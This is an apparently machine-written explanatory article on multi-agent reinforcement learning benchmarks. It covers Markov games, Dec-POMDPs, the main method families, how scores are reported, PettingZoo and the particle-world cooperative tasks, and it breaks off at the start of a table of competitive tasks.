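# Cooperative and competitive environments for testing multi-agent reinforcement learning

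## What a multi-agent testbed is and what it can measure

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, one leg of a robot or a soldier in a computer game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and in current work is nearly always a neural network. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) lists self-driving cars, traffic signals and the interacting parts of a factory as possible applications.

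Most MARL methods contain nothing specific to cars or factories and are meant to work on any problem of a certain mathematical form. The evidence that they do comes mainly from small simulated tasks, because learning by trial and error takes a great many trials. In this literature, a task is one environment with fixed rules and rewards, and a suite is a published set of tasks. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They trained some methods for 40 million time steps and used 138,916 hours of processor time, not counting the search for good settings. No fleet of real vehicles could supply that much experience. Small tasks also let an experimenter isolate a difficulty. For example, Papoudakis and colleagues chose one suite to stress rare rewards and another to stress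 a large choice of actions.

### What a task fixes

A task must specify who the agents are, what each observes, which actions each can take, what earns reward, and when an episode (one play-through) ends. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced a simple example, a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players each see the whole board. On each turn, both choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the computer carries out their choices in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal earns one point, the opponent loses one, and the board resets. For testing, Littman gave each step a one-in-ten chance of ending the game in a draw.

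Even small changes to such rules can affect what agents learn. If the computer always moved player A first, A would win every race for a square, and the agents would learn this.

The settings are also assumptions. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists assumptions that methods commonly rely on and real deployments often break, including a fixed number of agents, synchronised updates, stable observations and familiar partners. A good score in Littman's game is evidence about how a method performs with two players on a small, fully visible board. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether the same method copes with eleven players a side.

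### Markov games

The standard model of several agents in one changing environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined it for game theory, and Littman's paper brought it into machine learning. A Markov game consists of

$$\langle \mathcal N,\ \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A_i\},\ P,\ \{r_i\},\ \gamma\rangle$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal S$ the set of states, and $\mathcal A_i$ the actions open to agent $i$. The function $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ once every agent has acted in state $s$, and $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ is agent $i$'s reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected return, $\mathbb E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}]$, the sum of its rewards over the episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current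 state and actions are enough to fix the odds of what comes next. Where agents see only part of the state, the definition gains an observation function that gives each agent its own view.

A task is cooperative, competitive or something in between depending on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. The differences are easy to see in games with a single state and a single move, where a table of payoffs describes the whole task.

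With **shared rewards**, every agent receives the same number. Papoudakis and colleagues use a two-player example called the penalty game, in which one agent picks a row, the other a column, and both receive the entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} k & 0 & 10\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ 10 & 0 & k\end{pmatrix},\qquad k\le 0$$

Two corners give a reward of 10, but the agents have to choose the same one, and a mismatch gives them the penalty $k$. The middle gives only 2 but carries no penalty. Against a partner who still picks at random, a corner row earns $(k+10)/3$ on average and the middle row earns $2/3$. When $k$ is below −8, the middle looks better to each agent separately, although its reward is a fifth of what they could get by choosing the same corner.

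With **opposed rewards**, one side's gain is the other's loss. Littman's example is rock, paper, scissors, here with the row player's payoffs in that order:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it. The best policy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even.

With **mixed rewards**, the agents' interests partly overlap. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the two-player game with the actions "cooperate" and "defect" as a Markov game with one state. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 3. Team contests are mixed in a different way, since each agent shares interests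 with its teammates but not with its opponents.

### Dec-POMDPs

Most of the cooperative suites rest on a narrower model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. All agents share one reward, and none is sure to see the whole state. In the notation of Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, lightly adapted, it is

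$$\langle \mathcal N,\ \mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ P,\ r,\ \mathcal Z,\ O,\ \rho,\ \gamma\rangle .$$

The starting state comes from the distribution $\rho$. At every step, agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_i\in\mathcal Z$, drawn according to $O(s,i)$, and picks an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid\tau_i)$, which depends only on $\tau_i$, the history of its own observations and actions. The team then receives a single reward $r(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. The goal is to find the set of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of that reward.

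Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give two robots pushing a box as an example of decentralized control. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each must often act on its own sensor readings alone. They also proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and any exact algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

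Their proof constructs a task in which two agents each see only one randomly chosen square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it. The pair loses a point if the tiles break the rules for neighbours. Since neither agent knows where the other's square is, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies already encode a legal tiling of the whole grid. With three or more agents, the problem stays this hard even when their combined observations would reveal the full state, so the difficulty comes from how information is divided among the agents and not only from information they all lack.

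A worst-case result proves little about any particular benchmark, which may be far easier. But it does mean that nobody can certify a general method by theory alone, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

### What makes several learners harder than one

Take two robots and a box that moves only if both push. Early in training the second robot pushes one time in ten, and the first finds that pushing nearly always fails. Later the second robot pushes nine times in ten, and the same action in the same place nearly always works. No law of the simulation has changed. From the first robot's side the odds of the next state are

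$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2),$$

and they shift whenever $\pi_2$ does. This is non-stationarity. It removes the guarantee that ordinary single-agent learning will converge, and it spoils a common economy. As Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out, an agent cannot safely relearn from stored experience when that experience records partners who no longer behave that way.

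Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues describe a two-player soccer team that learns from the number of goals it scores. One player becomes the better shot. The team then does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They call the weaker player a "lazy agent". The opposite error occurs when a player is rewarded for a goal it neither caused nor saw, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

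Partial observability means that an agent's current view leaves out information it needs. In the mazes that Sunehag and colleagues built, each of two agents sees two squares to either side and four ahead. An agent must remember where its partner is when the partner moves behind it, and two corridors that look the same can require different moves. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so it has to treat those corridors the same, while a recurrent policy can use its memory of earlier observations to tell them apart.

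In practice, these difficulties are hard to separate. If the box fails to move, a robot that cannot see its partner cannot determine whether the cause was the partner trying something new, a slippery floor, or its own push.

### The method families

**Independent learning** gives each agent a single-agent method and treats everyone else as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL) an agent estimates an action value $Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$, the return it expects after taking action $a_i$ with history $\tau_i$, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts the policy directly. Each agent maximises

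$$L_i=\mathbb E\left[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{old}}(a_i\mid o_i)} .$$

The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted, and the ratio $\rho_i$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.2$, so raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. They suggest that this clipping also reduces non-stationarity, which is plausible because it is easier to learn alongside partners who change slowly.

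The other two families use **centralised training with decentralised execution**. During training, agents may use information that none of them will have during execution, when each acts only on its own observations. A simulator makes this easy because it already holds the full state in memory.

A **centralised critic** is a value estimate that sees the whole state or everyone's observations and serves only to train the policies. Lowe and colleagues built their method, MADDPG, on this idea. In its basic form the policy of agent $i$, with parameters $\theta_i$, moves in the direction

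$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\mathbb E\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\;Q_i(\mathbf x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right],$$

where $\mathbf x$ can be all the agents' observations together. The policy $\pi_i$ sees only $o_i$, while the critic $Q_i$ sees everything, including what the others did. Given every agent's action, the odds of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy, so the critic's environment stands still even as the agents change. MADDPG itself uses a variant for policies that output one definite action, and because it trains a separate critic per agent it also suits opposed and mixed rewards. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, though its central idea is everywhere. The usual choice now is MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent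 Games*, define by a single difference from IPPO: the value function receives global information where IPPO's receives only local observations. That makes the pair a handy experiment, since any gap between them reflects what the extra information is worth.

**Value decomposition** attacks credit assignment. Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, write the team's action value as a sum with one term per agent:

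$$Q_{\mathrm{tot}}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

Training requires only the sum of the agents' terms to match the team's rewards. When the sum is wrong, the error is used to adjust each agent's term, so the network learns each agent's share without being given it. The sum also makes it easy to choose a joint action, because the total is highest when each agent picks the action that maximizes its own term. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the team can find the best one by comparing 50 numbers.

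Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that this convenience does not require a sum. It is enough that the total never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\mathrm{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX therefore feeds the agents' values into a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. A second set of networks computes those weights from the full state, so the influence of each agent's contribution can vary widely between situations. QMIX cannot exactly represent a task where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. In the penalty game, for example, the second agent should take the third column if the first agent takes the top row, but the first column if the first agent takes the bottom row, so no single ranking of the columns fits both cases. Both VDN and QMIX also require a single team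 reward, so they cannot be included in comparisons where the learners' interests conflict.

**Parameter sharing** is used in all the families. The agents share one neural network, which learns from all their experience and usually takes an agent number as an extra input so that agents can still play different roles. Yu and colleagues share parameters wherever the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. Papoudakis and colleagues note that a single network can become a bottleneck when agents are dissimilar, so they ran their comparison both with and without sharing. Parameter sharing also makes the first family's name less accurate, because the "independent" learners of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues train shared networks, which is already a mild form of central training.

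### Reading a score

On cooperative tasks the usual score is the return. Its units depend on the task, so 40 in one environment and −15 in another cannot be compared. In battle games researchers prefer the win rate, which depends on the opponent. In Littman's soccer game, one player learned by ordinary Q-learning against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its finished games against random play and 76.3% against a hand-built opponent. Littman then froze the player and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen player won no games. Its play was deterministic, and in that game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Later work addresses this problem with Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, and exploitability, which is the most that a purpose-trained opponent can gain.

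Even a measure as simple as a win rate depends on several choices. Yu and colleagues play 32 test games after each round of training, score each run by the median of its last ten win rates, and report the median score over six runs. Papoudakis and colleagues test at 41 points during training and report the return at the best one, which favors methods that peak and then collapse. They also report the average return over all 41 points, which favors methods that learn quickly. They allow methods that cannot reuse old experience ten times as many steps as those that can, reasoning that simulated steps are easy to generate. Someone whose steps were hard to generate would object, and might rank the methods differently.

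Runs differ because each starts from its own random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the chance events of training. Researchers therefore repeat the training and report a mean with a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true mean. Five seeds remain common. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, uses five for both particle-world returns and battle win rates. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of control tasks with safety limits, gives a rough idea of whether five is enough, though it comes from outside the multi-agent field. Across eight tasks, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with twenty. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first runs happened to agree. A small gap between two methods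 at five seeds is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

To summarise results across a whole suite, *SACHI* (2026) rescales each task so that the worst competing method scores 0 and the best scores 1, then averages only the middle half of the results. This interquartile mean keeps one unusually good or bad run from deciding the ranking, but it cannot correct for unequal tuning. In *CRAX*, lowering the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a rival method.

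Even a carefully measured high score does not show how the agents achieved it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that agents can score well by using shortcuts that need neither memory nor real coordination.

### PettingZoo and the common interface

For years, incompatible software also made multi-agent methods hard to compare. Single-agent researchers had Gym, an OpenAI library whose commands for resetting an environment, sending an action and reading back the observation and reward had become the standard. By 2021, 669 software packages depended on it. Multi-agent research had no equivalent, so moving a method from one group's environment to another's meant rewriting the code that connected the method to the environment. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) aimed to provide a standard with *PettingZoo*, which offered 63 environments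 that all used the same set of commands. Until then, several of the classic suites, including the particle world, had existed as unmaintained research code that took a lot of work to run.

Agents in a Markov game all act at once, whereas agents in PettingZoo's main interface take turns. The program selects the next agent, gives it its latest observation and reward, and waits for its action. Terry and colleagues prove that the two descriptions are equally general, so the reasons for using turns are practical. Chess needs no dummy moves for the player who is waiting, and an agent that dies midway stops getting turns.

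Having agents act in turn also exposes a kind of bug that simultaneous code hides. Even in a simultaneous model, the computer nearly always processes agents one after another. Terry and colleagues found an example in a public version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clear a polluted river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. When two agents fired together, the first beam cleaned the near tile, and the second passed over it and cleaned the far one. Swapping the agents' numbers changed the outcome, and nobody had noticed the bug for years. PettingZoo also keeps a simultaneous interface for environments with very many agents, because stepping through them one at a time is slow.

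A shared library makes it much easier to run the same method on many tasks, but it does not make old and new results directly comparable. When Terry and colleagues swapped the order of two lines of code in one pursuit game, the agents learned to collect more reward. Two papers that name the same task may therefore have tested their methods on slightly different versions of it.

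## Cooperation in the particle world

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), or particle world, is a flat space in which a few discs move, push one another and, in some tasks, send messages. It grew out of research on language by Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), who asked in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* whether agents that never see human speech would develop a language if they needed one to reach their goals. Each agent had a goal that the others could not see and that often concerned another agent. For example, the blue agent's goal might be for the red agent to go to the green landmark. At every step an agent could emit one of 20 symbols with no preset meaning. Each agent also saw the world through its own randomly rotated frame, so agents had to identify landmarks by colour rather than with words like "left-most".

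During training, the agents developed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, once there were three agents, for the agents themselves. When they could neither use symbols nor see one another, they all headed for the average position of the landmarks. This is a sensible choice for an agent that can see every landmark but doesn't know which one matters, and the same behaviour appears in later results. The agents' mean reward in testing was −0.92 without symbols and −0.39 with them.

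Mordatch and Abbeel trained their agents by backpropagating through a fully differentiable simulation, which most MARL methods cannot do. This let them calculate how any small change to the policy would alter the return. Lowe and colleagues, who adopted the particle world later in 2017, trained agents from sampled experience alone, so they did not need a differentiable simulation. They also let agents differ in what they can observe and do, and added adversarial tasks.

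### Physics and upkeep

OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), the public code, contains nine tasks, one of them a single-agent task for debugging. All nine run on the same few lines of physics. A disc has a position $p$, a velocity $v$ and a mass of 1, and each step covers 0.1 units of time:

$$v \leftarrow 0.75\,v + 0.1\,F,\qquad p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,v$$

The force $F$ is the agent's own push plus any push from contact with other discs. Damping removes a quarter of the speed at every step, so a steady force $F$ gives a disc a top speed of $0.4F$. A disc that stops pushing at speed $v$ coasts a further $0.3v$, so an agent that pushes right up to a landmark will overshoot it. Mordatch and Abbeel had used stronger damping, which halved the speed at each step.

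Contact is soft. When the centres of two discs are a distance $d$ apart and their radii add up to $D$, each pushes the other away with a force of

$$100\,k\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{(D-d)/k}\right),\qquad k=0.001 .$$

The force between two overlapping discs is almost exactly 100 times their overlap, and it is almost zero when they don't overlap. An overlap of 0.05 gives a force of 5, which changes a disc's speed by 0.5 in one step. Messages involve no physics, and whatever an agent emits appears in the recipients' next observation.

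The tasks also share the defaults described in the Farama Foundation's *MPE*. Agents and landmarks typically start at random positions in a square that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, and an episode lasts 25 steps. At each step an agent that can move chooses one of four directions or stays idle.

OpenAI no longer maintains the particle world's code. The Farama Foundation, which runs PettingZoo, took over the tasks and later moved them from PettingZoo into a separate package, MPE2. According to its notice *MPE (moved to MPE2)*, the old import command now raises an error, but task names and version numbers are unchanged. MPE2 had its first full release in April 2026 and its latest in September, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026). The April release added three cooperative tasks. In Collect Treasure, some agents pick up treasures and carry them to others that can receive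 them. In Simple Formation, the agents form a circle around a landmark, and in Simple Line they space themselves evenly between two landmarks.

In its maintained version, the Farama Foundation made actions discrete by default, made rewards more consistent and tidied some observations. These changes are sensible, but they mean that the same score can mean different things in the old and new versions. OpenAI's archive notice recommends the maintained version for every purpose except comparison with results from the old one. OpenRL, a separate training library, has its own adapted version, which keeps the same time step and damping but adds walls.

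### Simple Spread

In Simple Spread, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into one another. Nobody tells them who should go where. The team part of the reward adds up, over the landmarks, the distance from each landmark $\ell$ to whichever agent is nearest:

$$R_{\text{team}} = -\sum_{\ell}\ \min_i\ \lVert p_i-\ell\rVert$$

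Each agent also loses 1 for every other agent it is touching. Agents are discs with a radius of 0.15, so two touch when their centres are less than 0.30 apart. In the Farama Foundation's code for *Simple Spread*, an agent's default reward is half the team term plus half its own collision penalty.

Suppose the landmarks are at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and ignore for the moment that the contact force would push overlapping agents apart.

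| Where the agents are | Team term | Collision penalties | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at (0,0) | −2 | −2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, −2 |
| Two at (0,0), one at (1,0) | −1 | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, −0.5 |
| One on each landmark | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, two landmarks are each one unit from the nearest agent, and each agent is touching two others. In the second row, only (0,1) is uncovered. The agent at (1,0) is correctly placed but still loses half a point per step because its partners have left a gap, which is a simple example of the credit assignment problem. If one of the two agents at (0,0) heads for the gap, the team term improves as it gets closer. If both go, they arrive together, leave (0,0) empty and earn the same reward as before. So the hard part of the task is deciding which of two similarly placed agents should move.

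Agents can't always get the reward of 0 in the last row. The landmarks are placed at random, and in about one layout in six, two of the three lie within 0.30 of each other, so agents standing exactly on both would collide. The agents also need time to reach their places, so even excellent play has a negative return.

Each agent observes 18 numbers: its own velocity and position, the relative positions of the three landmarks and its two partners, and four numbers for messages. The message numbers are always zero because agents in this task cannot send messages. The observation includes everything relevant except the partners' velocities.

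Strictly speaking, the default task is not a Dec-POMDP, because the agents receive different rewards in the second row. To run a method like VDN or QMIX, an experimenter must first combine the agents' rewards, for instance by adding them. Setting the weight of the individual part to zero also makes the rewards equal, but it removes the collision penalty.

Simple Formation and Simple Line reward coverage differently from Simple Spread. An algorithm first matches each agent to its own target position, and the shared reward is the negative mean distance between the agents and their targets, as the Farama Foundation's *Simple Formation* and *Simple Line* describe. Every agent's position therefore affects the score. In Simple Spread, one agent can be the nearest to all three landmarks, in which case the team term of the reward does not depend on where the other two agents are.

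### Speaker-Listener and Simple Reference

Simple Spread gives the agents nearly the same information. The two communication tasks divide it. In Speaker-Listener, one agent sees which of three landmarks is the target but cannot move. The other can move but doesn't know the target. It observes its own velocity, the relative positions of the landmarks and the speaker's latest message, 11 numbers in all. The pair's reward depends on how close the listener is to the right landmark. The speaker has three symbols to choose from. (The text of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener* lists ten words, but the interface accepts three.)

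In a perfect solution, the speaker uses a different symbol for each landmark and repeats it at every step, and the listener goes to the landmark that the symbol stands for. There are 27 ways to assign a symbol to each landmark, and six of them use three different symbols. These six codes work equally well, so the one a pair learns is a convention. If each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the six, a speaker from one successful run and a listener from another will fully understand each other only one time in six. A high score in this task therefore shows that two agents learned a code together, but not that either could communicate with an agent it had not trained with.

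Simple Reference has the same three landmarks, but both agents speak and listen. Each has its own target, which only its partner knows. At every step, an agent chooses one of ten words and one of five movements, which gives 50 combined actions. By default, half of the reward in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* depends on individual distance to a target and half on the average over both agents.

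### The argument for a centralised critic

Lowe and colleagues used these tasks to argue for MADDPG and its centralised critics. Early in training, the speaker's code is still changing, so a symbol that meant "red" may later mean "blue". The listener can then receive the same message, make the same movement and get a different reward, with nothing in its own observations to explain why. A critic that also receives the speaker's observation and action avoids this problem, because the dynamics stay fixed once everyone's actions are known.

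Lowe and colleagues backed this up with a small game meant to show how badly ordinary policy-gradient learning copes with more agents. Each of $N$ agents picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns $R=1$ if all of them pick 1 and nothing otherwise. If agent $i$ picks 1 with probability $\theta_i$, a single play of the game gives the following estimate of how to change $\theta_i$:

$$g_i = R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i}-\frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right)$$

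When all the agents pick 1, each estimate is 2, and they correctly shift towards 1. Otherwise $R$ is zero, so the estimates are zero and the agents learn nothing. The chance that one sample points the right way is therefore $0.5^N$, which is one in four for two agents and one in 1,024 for ten.

Lowe and colleagues state this result for a game that rewards agents whenever all their actions match, but their proof rewards them only when they all pick 1. If all zeros earned the same reward as all ones, the true gradient would be zero when agents start out equally likely to pick 0 or 1, because neither direction would be better.

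The game shows that a raw gradient from one sample is weak, but not that a centralised critic would fix it. In a game with a single move, even a perfect centralised critic can only return the reward for the joint action that the team just played, so putting it into the basic policy-gradient formula gives exactly the same estimate and the same $0.5^N$. A perfect critic that took only agent $i$'s own action as input would do better here. It would assign a value of $0.5^{N-1}$ to picking 1 and zero to picking 0, and the step would point the right way unless every agent picked 0. None of this refutes MADDPG, because the version that Lowe and colleagues ran instead follows the slope of the critic as the agent's own action varies, but the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

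### The 2017 results and MADDPG since

In Speaker-Listener, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0% of test episodes after 25,000 training episodes. DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, reached it in 32.0%, and four other single-agent methods scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. Lowe and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and observed that in the failed runs the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had done without symbols.

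Learners get stuck there because the middle is a good choice for a listener that gets no information from the messages. With the landmarks of the earlier example, a listener at the centroid is on average 0.65 from the target, compared with 0.67 if it always goes to the landmark at (0,0) and 0.80 if it always goes to one of the other two. Once the listener ignores the messages, nothing the speaker does affects the reward, so the speaker has no reason to develop a code. Lowe and colleagues give the related explanation that the speaker is penalized when it uses the right symbol but the listener goes the wrong way.

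Waiting in the middle of the landmarks can't explain all the results, though. The average distance to the target was 0.456 for DDPG but 3.333 for REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods. The REINFORCE distance is greater than the diagonal of the square in which the landmarks start, so the REINFORCE listeners were not waiting in the middle.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods learned when Lowe and colleagues made the problem easier, either by asking the listener only to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step or by fixing the starting positions and spacing them evenly. These methods could therefore form a code between speaker and listener, but they failed when the listener also had to learn to navigate over many steps from a different layout each time.

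The methods differed much less on Simple Spread. With three agents, MADDPG's average distance to the landmarks was 1.767 against 1.858 for DDPG, about 5% lower, and it had 0.209 collisions per episode against 0.375, or 44% fewer. With six agents, the distances were nearly identical (3.345 and 3.350), and MADDPG had 14% fewer collisions. These figures come from only three seeds and have no measure of variation, so they are weak evidence, especially for the six-agent comparison.

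MADDPG later performed worse than most of the other methods on most tasks in the nine-method comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, and MAPPO has largely replaced it. The 84.0% figure is also dated, because it comes from comparing MADDPG with single-agent methods from before 2018, all with reactive policies and a training budget of about 625,000 steps.

More recent work by Tessera and colleagues gives a better idea of how much the central critic itself contributes. They trained MAPPO and its independent counterpart IPPO for 10 million steps, sixteen times as long, with ten seeds and separate networks for each agent. They ran each method with and without memory and calculated the median difference in return between matched runs.

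| Task | How missing information reaches an agent | Gain from memory | Gain from a centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | Ten-word messages, both ways | 6.50 | 2.02 |
| Speaker-Listener | Three-word messages, one way | 14.84 | 1.60 |
| Simple Spread | Watching the partners | 2.50 | 0.96 |

The rewards have different scales across tasks, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. In all three tasks, memory added more than the centralised critic did. It added about nine times as much in Speaker-Listener, the task that made MADDPG well known. Lowe and colleagues could not have seen this because none of the policies in their experiments had a memory.

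### How information shapes coordination

Tessera and colleagues also examined how the agents were coordinating. They looked at recurrent MAPPO agents on the three tasks and measured which parts of the available information predicted what an agent did. Their measure of history use, for example, is

$$\frac{I(H;A\mid O)}{H(A\mid O)} .$$

The denominator is how uncertain an agent's action $A$ remains once its current observation $O$ is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty disappears once its history $H$ is also known. A value of 0 means the history removes none of this uncertainty, and 1 means it removes all of it. Two companion measures apply across agents. Private information flow measures how much one agent's history and current observation help predict another agent's action, beyond what the other agent has seen itself. Directed action information uses only one agent's past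 and averages its predictive value over the episode.

In Speaker-Listener, directed action information was the highest of the three tasks, above 0.15, while history use was moderate, at about 0.10. This fits a task in which everything the listener needs comes through one narrow, one-way channel. In Simple Spread, which has no messages, history use and private information flow were the highest of the three. Each agent there has to work out from its partners' movements which landmark each will take. In Simple Reference, all these measures were low, and history use fell during training to about 0.06. Tessera and colleagues explain that with ten words available, the partner can supply the target again at every step, so the agent has little need to remember it. They conclude that bottlenecks in information flow mainly determine what kind of coordination agents learn.

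This account of the differences between the tasks is convincing, but it fits poorly with the gains from memory. Simple Reference had the lowest history use, but memory still raised its return by 6.50. The gain of 14.84 in Speaker-Listener is even more surprising, because the best solution requires practically no memory. If the speaker repeats its symbol, a reactive listener has everything it needs in its current observation from the second step on.

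One possible explanation is that a speaker in training picks its symbols partly at random, so a listener that remembers several of them can infer the meaning more reliably than one that hears only the last. Another is that recurrent networks just learn these tasks more easily. Either way, the gain shows that memory helped these methods within this budget, not that the task requires it. Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe learned behaviour and that a stronger or weaker method could produce a different profile. Memory has a simpler use in Simple Spread, where an agent that remembers its partners' last positions can work out their speed, which the observation doesn't include.

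A test with noisy observations is consistent with the general pattern. Tessera and colleagues added random errors to the observations of reactive IPPO agents, up to half the normal variation of each value. Performance fell further in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, as one would expect if agents in Simple Spread rely more on their current observations. The test covered only two tasks and one method, so it is little more than a consistency check.

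In an earlier, neater experiment on the same question, Mordatch and Abbeel kept the goals fixed and changed only how one agent could learn another's goal for it. When agents had no symbols but could see each other's gaze, the agent with the goal looked at the landmark and its partner went there. When they could see positions but not gaze, the agent with the goal led its partner to the landmark, although it received no reward for going there itself. When the partner could neither see nor hear the agent with the goal, that agent pushed it to the landmark. The environment also affected the language the agents developed. In worlds with only one landmark, no word for that landmark appeared. Agents also typically gave the word for "go" before the destination, because the listener could start moving while it waited for the rest.

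### Limits and uses

The standard cooperative tasks all have two or three agents and last 25 steps. Simple Spread can be run with more agents, but with $N$ agents and $N$ landmarks each agent observes $6N$ numbers, so a critic that takes in every agent's observations receives $6N^2$, which is 54 for three agents and 5,400 for thirty. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that this growth was a weakness of their method, but they tested it on tasks too small to show the weakness.

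The rewards are also dense. An agent gets feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer to its goal. It doesn't have to find a long sequence of correct actions before receiving any reward, so a method that explores badly can still do well in these environments.

Apart from the hidden targets, the agents can see nearly everything. MPE2 now has options that restrict an agent's view to the nearest few partners or landmarks, but these may not make Simple Spread much harder. The current edition of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* notes that agents can generally still solve the task by each covering nearby landmarks. The same edition also describes a mode that leaves out the collision penalty early in training and another that ends the episode once all the landmarks are covered. A reported return means little unless the paper also gives these settings.

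Even with the settings known, the return is hard to interpret. A return of −40 in Simple Spread could come from slow agents that end up in the right places or from fast ones that keep colliding. MPE2 can therefore report extra figures, such as the number of landmarks covered, but these also need care. In the PettingZoo version, the function that counts collisions for such reports doesn't exclude the agent itself, so it always counts at least one. The reward function doesn't have this error.

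However, the particle world takes very little compute. Each step requires only a handful of additions per disc, and the agents receive short lists of numbers, so they don't have to learn to interpret images first. Tessera and colleagues could run ten seeds for every combination of method and memory, where Lowe and colleagues had used three for Simple Spread. The simplicity also makes failures easy to diagnose. When a listener drifts to the middle of the landmarks, an observer can tell that communication is failing.

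The suite's other strength is that it lets researchers control what each agent knows, although they could make better use of this. The three tasks in the 2026 case study differ in more than their communication channels. Simple Spread has an extra agent and a collision penalty, and the speaker in Speaker-Listener cannot move. Any of these could account for part of the difference in behaviour. A cleaner test would change only the vocabulary size in Simple Reference, which is one number in the code, from ten words to three and then to two. With two words, a single word can no longer identify one of three targets, so the agents would have to spread the message over several steps.

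## Competition in the particle world

In each of the particle world's four competitive tasks, at least one agent loses when another succeeds. These tasks use the same physics and 25-step episodes as the cooperative tasks.

| Task | Sides | Speed | Who has private information | Where the rewards conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey (Simple Tag) | Three predators, one prey | Prey is 30% faster | Nobody | Touches between predator and prey |
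| Physical deception (Simple Adversary) | Two teammates, one adversary | Equal | Teammates know the target | Adversary's distance to the target |
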